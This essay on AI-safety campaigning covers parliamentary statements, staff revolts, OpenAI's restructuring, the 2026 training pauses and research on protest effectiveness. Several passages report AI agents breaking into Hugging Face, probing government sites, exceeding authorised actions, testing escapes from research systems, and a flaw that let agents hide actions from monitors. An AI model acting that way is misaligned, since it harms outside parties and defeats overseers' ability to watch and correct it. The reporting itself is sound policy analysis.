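|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, for AI regulation | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | No law |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 | No law |
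| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | Contributed to the 2016 referendum |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI's pace is impressive, given that it had about three staff working on Parliament and few members had considered its subject before. The rate falls to about 6.3 signatures a month if counted from September 2024, when García Martínez says the group began asking for them. But speed does not seem to determine which campaigns get a law. The Big Ask had signatures from 64% of MPs, though only on a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. ControlAI has signatures from about 46 MPs, or 7%.

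Some of its supporters have done more than sign. One MP interrupted a briefing to ask what he could do about the problem, and García Martínez says she now suggests next steps much earlier in the conversation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from other parties proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that in September Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack cannot have prompted the March amendment, because it happened four months later.

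In September 2026 the government rejected an emergency shutdown power. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes its argument that blocking models in Britain would not stop others from developing or misusing them elsewhere. In October ministers proposed a far more limited amendment of their own, which would help them learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Nobody has shown that the campaign led to it. Sobel's ban was due for its second reading on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that it would go little further, since bills from individual members rarely become law.

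ControlAI had mostly been talking to people who could not make the decision. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and others who favour the technology, and roughly one with ControlAI. In the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Da Rui and Fournes argued that a briefing will not move a legislator to act unless constituents have already put pressure on her. The British case suggests that many legislators will sign and speak without that pressure, but that their support is not enough to make a government act.

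ControlAI has begun to repeat the method abroad. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and a parliamentary committee then held hearings on superintelligence. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counts these hearings among the group's results, and ControlAI staff were among the witnesses. The Canadian statement goes further than the British one by calling for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with a way to check compliance. Its supporters include two former cabinet ministers and every Bloc Québécois MP, according to AI Governance Tracker. In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices by spring 2026.

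### The Security Council and Congress

In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council, and Hinton briefed members of Congress. Few campaigners reach such an audience. The Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them. Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The United States and China announced talks on AI two days after the briefing, but these came out of a summit between their presidents.

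Congress has since moved a little toward regulating AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI by early December, each of which would let a new regulator block dangerous models. Hinton may have influenced some of the people behind them, but so may the Hugging Face attack, voters, and Amodei's essay that September on slowing development. Unless a sponsor explains what changed her mind, the briefing can be credited with little more than drawing attention.

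### Whether the warnings helped or harmed

Signing one of these statements doesn't commit anyone to act on it. Musk signed a letter calling for a pause and then started a competing AI company. But some signers risk more than others. A company head risks little by agreeing that extinction would be bad, while an OpenAI employee who endorses a ban on superintelligence may damage his career. Among legislators, the first ten signers probably showed more conviction than the last ten, who didn't have to worry about signing alone. The later signers may matter more in a vote, however, since a parliament counts every member's vote equally.

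Insiders, by contrast, may soften what they say to keep being invited back. ControlAI's experience suggests that the fear of losing access can be exaggerated, at least with ordinary legislators, since more than a hundred of them signed despite the word its advisers had told it to drop. That experience is weaker evidence about ministers, whom the group has hardly met.

Insiders can also grow too close to the companies. Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit, later took a senior post at Anthropic while still chairing a government research agency. Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to ask how the government had assessed the conflict of interest. Some activists call the broader danger "safetywashing", where a company looks responsible because it employs or supports people who worry about safety, but carries on as before.

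Warnings from company heads attract the most suspicion. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes Altman's as "fear-based marketing", on the theory that people will want to buy a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, complains in City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* that some of the companies that say AI could destroy humanity also lobby against regulating it. The warnings may be marketing, but legislators now quote them when they propose bans and shutdown powers.

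People with less commercial interest in AI say much the same thing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, insisted that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI follow human intentions, agreed and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Their sincerity makes marketing a poor explanation for these warnings as a whole, though it doesn't show that the estimate is right.

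The most damaging charge is that the warnings helped start the race. An ambitious person or government who believes AI could become powerful enough to take over the world may decide to build it first. OpenAI began in something like this way. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades warning about superintelligence, had helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Several OpenAI staff later left, partly over safety concerns, and founded Anthropic.

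So the early warnings may have reached the last stage of the outcome ladder, a change in what developers build, but in the wrong direction. The size of that change depends on what would have happened without them. Large companies were already investing heavily in AI after breakthroughs in image recognition in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. A race would probably have started anyway, perhaps a few years later and with fewer people in it who worried about the outcome. The charge is much weaker against the letters of 2023, because ChatGPT had already drawn investors' attention to AI by attracting millions of users.

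Governments are a more open question. Hunt concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence, but replies that they could lose control of their own weapons, and then winning the race would not make them safe. Campaigners who tell a defence minister only how powerful AI will be may therefore encourage him to build it. Convincing him that nobody could control it would give him a reason not to. Politicians can easily take away both messages. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Luciana Berger, the peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed (2026) that success would mean the government recognising superintelligence as a security threat, putting guardrails in place and investing heavily in Britain's own AI.

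## Changing what AI companies do

AI developers can change their plans without waiting for a legislature. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training, although no regulator had ordered them to. Campaigners want to know why, because whatever persuaded the companies might work again. Staff, customers, investors and regulators all have some influence over a developer, and people had already tried to work through each of these groups.

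### Who has a hold on a developer

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rival companies will hire those who do. A developer that upsets its researchers may lose them to a competitor. Staff also see what outsiders can't, which makes their warnings more credible and more embarrassing for the company.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes using recruitment to influence other companies. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures, and he is describing his own company's success. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that applicants who want to fit in may praise a practice they hardly care about,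 which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance. Amodei also concedes that this influence is strongest when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading speeds everyone up.

Customers supply revenue, and most can switch to a similar chatbot in minutes. Investors can attach conditions to the money that pays for the next model. Regulators' powers depend partly on a company's legal form. State attorneys general supervise charities and their assets much more closely than ordinary companies, and OpenAI began as a charity.

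None of these groups necessarily wants caution. Researchers who own shares gain when the company grows, and investors usually want it to grow faster.

### Staff revolts at Google and OpenAI

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter that April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and about a dozen people resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and within a week it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

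The staff almost certainly caused that decision. Google's executives had reportedly hoped the business would grow to $250 million a year, and nobody outside the company was pressing them nearly as hard as the staff were. But other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles, and Demis Hassabis co-wrote an explanation that referred to global competition for leadership in AI. Google had become less tolerant of protest by its staff. After sit-ins in 2024 against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, it dismissed about 50 employees by the protesters' count and kept the contract.

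Staff had much more power at OpenAI in November 2023, and they used it to restore the leadership. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity. The board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

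The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but it would have been left with no staff. Employees may have sincerely thought the board had behaved badly, since it barely explained itself. They were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many would have lost a fortune if the deal had collapsed. A campaigner who hopes that staff will restrain a developer has to expect them to consider the value of their shares too.

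In the spring of 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares from departing staff who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company released former staff from the promise. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to accept criticism, set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

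No leading company adopted the whole list. In 2025 California's SB 53 protected some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. The letter may have helped, though the bill's sponsor had already put whistleblower protections in SB 1047, an earlier bill he introduced four months before the letter.

### The fight over OpenAI's legal form

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. OpenAI's charity would have received shares but given up control of the company. Opponents mainly appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could object to the change. More than 60 Californian organisations petitioned the state's attorney general, and in April 2025 former employees, legal scholars and Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter against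 the plan. Elon Musk was also suing to stop it.

The following month OpenAI said the charity would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. Companies seldom name the people who changed their minds, so this is good evidence that regulators mattered. The evidence that campaigners mattered is weaker, because both attorneys general had begun asking questions before the open letter. Campaigners probably gave the attorneys general arguments and made it somewhat easier politically for them to act.

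Investors were pushing in the other direction. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI but could halve that amount if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025. Under the final terms that October, investors got rid of a cap on their profits, while the charity kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors. The charity's safety committee also kept the power to stop a release.

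This effort left the most durable result of any attempt to influence companies before 2026, because two states can enforce the terms. But it preserved a board's right to intervene, which can be hard for a board to use, as the events of November 2023 showed.

### Boycotting ChatGPT

In early 2026, the QuitGPT campaign began asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It objected to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political committee, and to immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. By mid-February about 17,000 people had signed up. The campaign grew sharply at the end of the month, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon just after Anthropic had lost its Pentagon work for refusing to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The organisers soon claimed 1.5 million participants. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps, estimated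 that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before.

The organisers' count included people who had only signed a pledge or shared a message. Even if all 1.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, less than 2% of its reported annual revenue of more than $20 billion. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time.

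Within days OpenAI added clearer limits on domestic surveillance to the Pentagon contract, and Altman admitted that he had rushed the deal. The boycott may have contributed, as may objections from many OpenAI employees. Many who left ChatGPT moved to Anthropic's Claude, which briefly became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The boycott was a success for people who opposed the Pentagon deal, but less so for people who want frontier development to slow down, because it moved money from one frontier developer to another.

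### What caused the pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its 2023 promise to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new policy no longer required a pause if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Seven months later, its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause without adequate safeguards |
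| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI workers publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra, its next flagship model |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports on the Hugging Face incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses that it has paused some riskier training |
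| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a second, broader pause |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be extremely good at cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped training the models it meant to release with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

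The timing supports OpenAI's account, although a company has reasons to leave staff pressure out of its explanation. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, and says it immediately stopped some of the riskiest work. Those first restrictions therefore seem to have come before the staff's statement, and so not to have been caused by it. OpenAI also focused on restricting work in which models could run code or reach the internet, as a company would after a break-in. If it had wanted to slow progress in general, it would more likely have limited computing power or the strength of new models.

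The slowdown on Astra has a partly separate explanation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in 2025, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this rule required the slowdown. OpenAI acted once it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI also said that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It might therefore have slowed Astra even without the attack or the staff's statement.

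OpenAI's second pause followed another incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had gained limited access to the internet, while KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to what agents had done on government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to its own models' behaviour. That also seems true in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

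OpenAI put the word "pacing" in the title of its August announcement, three weeks after the staff used it in the title of their statement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses the staff's whole phrase and links to their statement. This shared wording is weaker evidence of the staff's influence than it would normally be, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed the statement. Both companies' leaders might have used the phrase even if someone other than the staff had persuaded them.

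An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose an investigator initially sees a 25% chance that the statement was decisive, meaning that the essay would not have appeared without it. She thinks there is a 90% chance that Amodei would borrow the phrase if the statement was decisive, and a 60% chance if it was not. Finding the phrase in the essay raises her estimate only to 33%.

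Staff more clearly influenced how the incident became a public issue. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, says that some OpenAI staff and outside researchers pressed for a proper investigation. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR's findings then shocked Coxon, who resigned days later. His warning spread widely, and within about a week Amodei and Altman had endorsed slowing down. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so people would have heard of it anyway, but without the investigation and the resignation they might have taken it for an ordinary hack. Amodei notes that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

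In July, the staff had asked for government help in building the means to slow the whole industry, and neither company gave them that. Coxon's resignation also came too late to explain the August pause.

**Expected regulation.** Companies may restrain themselves to try to avoid stricter regulation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating several AI companies and was likely to demand documents and testimony from executives. Congress was also asking questions. But the president publicly opposed a slowdown, so companies had little reason to expect the federal government to force one.

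Regulation explains the White House accord much better than the companies' earlier promises do. Meta and Nvidia had not promised what OpenAI and Anthropic had, yet all four signed it on the same day, at the president's invitation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to: internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to review the results. None of these measures limits how quickly a company may develop stronger AI. The accord has no means of enforcement, though President Trump called it "morally binding". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Washington was considering whether to give it legal force.

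A slowdown serves the commercial interests of whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but does not think the industry should police itself. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and China seemed too far behind to overtake them, so they had less to lose by slowing down than they would have in a closer race.

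Commercial interest explains the friendly reception better than it explains the pauses, which cost money. OpenAI reported great expense and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced its longest delay yet. If Amodei had wanted only to impress investors, he would have had less reason to continue after the share sale. A sceptic could reply that a company with $81 billion of new money can afford to wait.

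OpenAI probably wouldn't have paused either time without the incidents, except for the work on Astra that its own policy already covered. The staff probably did more to bring about the essay and the endorsements that followed it. Altman's account fits either cause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Those weeks included the attack, the staff's statement and METR's report.

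Commercial interest may be the main reason the changes have been small. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in all, and it began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September, 27 days after it had slowed work on the model. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk expects that research will not slow much, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. OpenAI did this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That protected customers, but OpenAI could keep using what it had learned, and an AI takeover could begin with a model that no customer has used.

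### After the pauses

OpenAI restarted training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It disclosed this on 23 October. In the meantime, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

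The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI also dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on the day training resumed. All three had signed the staff's statement in July. The company had been looking for the source of a press report that Astra's new design showed less of its reasoning. Current models write out much of their reasoning as text, which people can read for signs of trouble, and Balesni had been urging companies to agree to preserve this.

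OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The three deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. Balesni and Korbak had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside researcher, which Korbak calls basic security practice. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

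The dismissals may discourage other employees even if they were justified. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. That would weaken the main promise made in September, when Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can read documents and test models, but they also need employees to tell them where to look.

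Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators access, with limits. In October Anthropic gave METR's staff office space and access to its internal tools, but told its employees not to share the designs of its models. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering.

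In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI described the arrangement as keeping its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Those commitments are weaker, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have kept them while doing less than Altman promised. A weak industry-wide agreement can give a company an excuse to retreat from a stronger promise of its own.

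On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is right, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed failures it could hardly ignore. Smaller research projects are continuing and will recover some of the lost time.

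The companies also set deadlines for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have independent directors review their compliance by the same date.

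### Whether promises survive competition

Voluntary promises matter most when they become expensive to keep, which is also when companies are most tempted to drop them.

| Promise | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google will not build AI for weapons | 2018 | Google dropped it in 2025 |
| OpenAI will give a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence | 2023 | OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, after its leader complained of struggling for computing power |
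| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards are inadequate | 2023 | Anthropic loosened it in February 2026 |
| OpenAI will require safeguards while developing a "Critical" model | 2025 revision | OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026, then released it the next month |
| OpenAI will admit evaluators with employee-like access | September 2026 | Partly kept by November |

These examples are few and uneven, and people notice broken promises more than kept ones. Still, Google and Anthropic both cited competitors when they abandoned open-ended commitments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* in February that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax some safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them.

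A company can more easily keep a promise that delays it by less than its lead over competitors. Amodei says that the leading US developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead and less than a quarter of a six-month lead, while a six-month pause would wipe out either. The pauses of 2026 were all short enough for the companies to survive commercially, so they are weak evidence of whether any company would accept a long one.

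Promises can still be useful before companies break them. The *Preparedness Framework* gave OpenAI's staff and outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and OpenAI acted on the framework in August. But OpenAI's leaders can reject their own safety group's recommendations, with only a board committee to oversee them. Amodei now says that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, and he wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside tests and limits on the pace of development.

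He has also said that Anthropic will extend its delay if its security is not good enough by January. That promise will be much harder to keep if a competitor releases a much stronger model before then.

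## Protest and mass organisation

A company that breaks a safety promise usually faces only mild consequences. Protesters try to make them more severe, or to get politicians to do so, and a protest could help them in four ways. It can get into the news and remind people of an issue they rarely think about. It can show politicians how many voters care enough to spend a day protesting. It can recruit people for other work, since those who meet on a march may later write letters, raise money and knock on doors together. It can also disrupt something their opponent needs, such as a road or an office, so that protesters can offer to stop in return for a concession.

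A politician learns something from a crowd only if its size surprises her, so a tiny march may convince her that few people care. A handful of people can make the news by causing disruption, but the coverage may be hostile. Disruption also gives protesters bargaining power only over an opponent it harms. A strike by the engineers who train a model would stop the training, but blocking an AI company's front door only delays some of its staff for a morning, because the computers are elsewhere and keep running.

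### Using rain to measure a protest's effect

Protests tend to be largest where people already agree with them, so comparing towns with large marches to towns with small ones would credit the marches with votes that people would have cast anyway.

Researchers get around this problem by using rain, which keeps people at home. After adjusting for how often it rains in each place at that time of year, whether it rains on a given day is a matter of luck. In a hypothetical example, two groups of otherwise similar towns hold protests on the same day, and the dry towns average 800 marchers while the wet ones average 500. At the next election, the dry towns each cast 3,600 more votes than the wet ones for the party the protesters favoured. Dividing 3,600 by the 300 extra marchers gives 12 votes per marcher.

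If rain also shortened the speeches and sent camera crews home, some of the 3,600 votes came from longer speeches and more coverage rather than larger crowds, and 12 is too high. The figure also applies only to people who would stay home in the rain, and they may be less influential than committed protesters.

Researchers check the method with placebo tests, repeating the calculation using rain on days when nobody protested. If rain on those days predicts the election result equally well, something other than the protest probably explains the link between rain and the result.

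The best-known study of this kind concerns the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for income tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) estimates that each additional protester produced about 12.6 more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. The standard error is 4.2, so the true figure is probably between about 4 and 21. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts. Rain on the placebo dates, from 1980 to 2008, never produced as large a cumulative effect.

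Each protester has only one vote, so the rallies must have had effects beyond the protesters' own votes. Madestam and colleagues think personal contact and recruitment explain more of this than signals to politicians do. Places with dry rallies later had more local activists, more donations to a Tea Party committee and larger protests the following year, and many organisers of local groups had first met at a rally. The rallies probably didn't work by showing politicians what their districts believed. Rain is unrelated to those beliefs, so a politician misled by low turnout on a rainy day would have corrected the mistake as better information arrived, yet the effect on how members of Congress voted did not fade.

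Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, also seems to have had lasting effects. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) found that people in places where it rained that day were less supportive of environmental spending in surveys from 1977 to 1993. Birth defects, which pollution can cause, were also more common there in the 1980s. Rain on nearby days had no such effect. The evidence on pollution itself is weaker, since only carbon monoxide, one of the five pollutants they examined, showed a clear change.

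Two later studies are less convincing. Larreboure and González (2021) wanted to use rain to study the Women's March of January 2017, but rain did not predict turnout, so they let a statistical procedure pick a combination of weather measures instead. They estimated that an extra 1% of a county's population marching raised the vote share of women candidates in 2018 by about 12.7 percentage points. But such a procedure is more likely to find a pattern by chance when it has more measures to choose from.

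Klein Teeselink and Melios (2021) concluded that the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, after a policeman killed George Floyd, helped the Democrats in that year's presidential election. They based this on a link between rain during the protests and the election result, but their study failed its placebo tests. Rain also predicted the result in six of nine periods without the protests, and rain in the fortnight from 29 April, about a month before the protests began, predicted it almost as strongly as rain during them. They suggest that a wet June often follows a wet April. That may be true, but the effect of the protests still can't be separated from that of something else.

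Violent protest can have the opposite effect. Wasow (2020) used rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968. The violence shifted an estimated 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in that year's close presidential election. Counties near nonviolent civil rights protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6% to 2.5%, but that comparison does not use rainfall, so those counties may have been changing anyway.

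### Fourteen waves of protest

Researchers prefer to study famous protests, and some protests are famous because change followed them. Chance can also make a protest look effective. A commenter on *Protest movements*, a forum post about research by the British group Social Change Lab, notes that the usual statistical threshold gives a false positive in one of every twenty tests where there is no effect. If researchers studied a thousand protests that had no effect, about fifty would appear to have worked.

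In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) used a database of 110,000 American protests and other political actions to identify 14 large waves between 2017 and 2022, so that they would avoid selecting only successful movements. The topics included guns, immigration, race, women's rights, the climate and a possible war with Iran. For some waves, they could use a survey that questioned about 1,000 adults every day for a year and a half.

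Online attention to the protesters' issue rose sharply but returned to normal within two weeks. Opinions on policy and voting intentions hardly changed. The exception was the wave after George Floyd's death, when people's views on race became more liberal and support for the Democrats rose, although some of those results depended on the method. Size doesn't explain the exception, because three of the other waves were larger, including the first Women's March, which drew more than 4 million people.

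A protest often follows an event that would have changed opinions by itself, such as a school shooting. Gethin and Pons therefore looked separately at six waves of protest that no single event had triggered. After those waves, people were no more likely than before to name the protesters' issue as one of the country's most important problems. The revised version of the paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, adds that protests generally provoke no backlash unless they turn violent. It also suggests that the Floyd protests worked because they broke more rules than an orderly march does. A single case is weak evidence for that explanation, especially when it began with a killing that millions of people had watched on video.

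Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a study by Brehm and Gruhl which found that Germans were 1.2% more likely to report concern about the climate in the two weeks after a climate protest. The fund gives money to protest groups and has an interest in such findings, but this one is modest and covers only two weeks, the same length of time that American protests held people's attention.

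The Tea Party result and these null results can both be right. National surveys would miss a movement that gained strength in particular counties, and local comparisons miss any effect a protest has through national television. The studies also measure effects at different times. Earth Day seems to have changed only the people who were at school in 1970, so a survey of adults that summer would have found nothing. An effect that slow would be of little use to campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

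The Tea Party rallies also left behind local groups that met regularly. Many recent protests came together on social media, without stable leadership, and dispersed afterwards. On this evidence, organisers have reason to expect little from an average march and to care a great deal about whether participants stay in touch afterwards.

### Why 400 marchers do not make 5,000 votes

On 11 July 2026, about 400 people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). At the Tea Party estimate of 12.6 votes per protester, they would have produced about 5,000 votes. Statistical error in that estimate alone would give a range of 1,700 to 8,300, and the calculation has much worse problems.

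It is unclear which candidates would gain votes from a rally about AI. Tea Party supporters nearly all wanted Republicans to win, so a bigger rally helped the same party everywhere. People who fear AI belong to both parties, and in most districts neither candidate has made AI an issue. A thousand newly worried voters could split evenly between the candidates without changing the result.

An AI movement could solve this by attaching itself to one party, but it would risk losing the other party's support. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in America and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs".

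The Tea Party estimate also comes from comparing many places. The Tea Party held rallies in 542 counties on one day, with an average of 815 people per county, and national organisations were ready to enrol those who came. The rallies' effects were local. The AI marchers chose San Francisco because the AI companies are there, and the heads of those companies are not elected.

Finally, the Tea Party was unusually successful. As a crude correction, suppose that one wave of protest in fourteen works as well as the Tea Party did and the rest achieve nothing. The expected gain then falls to 0.9 votes per marcher, or 360 votes for the whole march, before adjusting for the missing party.

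### The 3.5% figure

Protesters often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population joins it. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who with Maria Stephan compiled a record of several hundred campaigns since 1900. No campaign in that record had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth has since identified two that failed despite reaching that level, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain in 2011.

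These campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupying army or win independence. Very large crowds can achieve that because soldiers and officials start refusing orders, and the government can no longer rule. Crowds can't disable a company in the same way if its staff keep coming to work. Even if protesters brought down a government over AI, its successor would still have to pass a law, and developers in other countries would not have to obey it.

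The 3.5% figure is also weak evidence that large crowds cause campaigns to succeed. Few campaigns ever reached 3.5%, most successful ones had fewer people, and crowds grow when a regime already looks likely to fall. Gethin and Pons cite Chenoweth's later finding that nonviolent campaigns have recently succeeded less often than at any time in more than a century.

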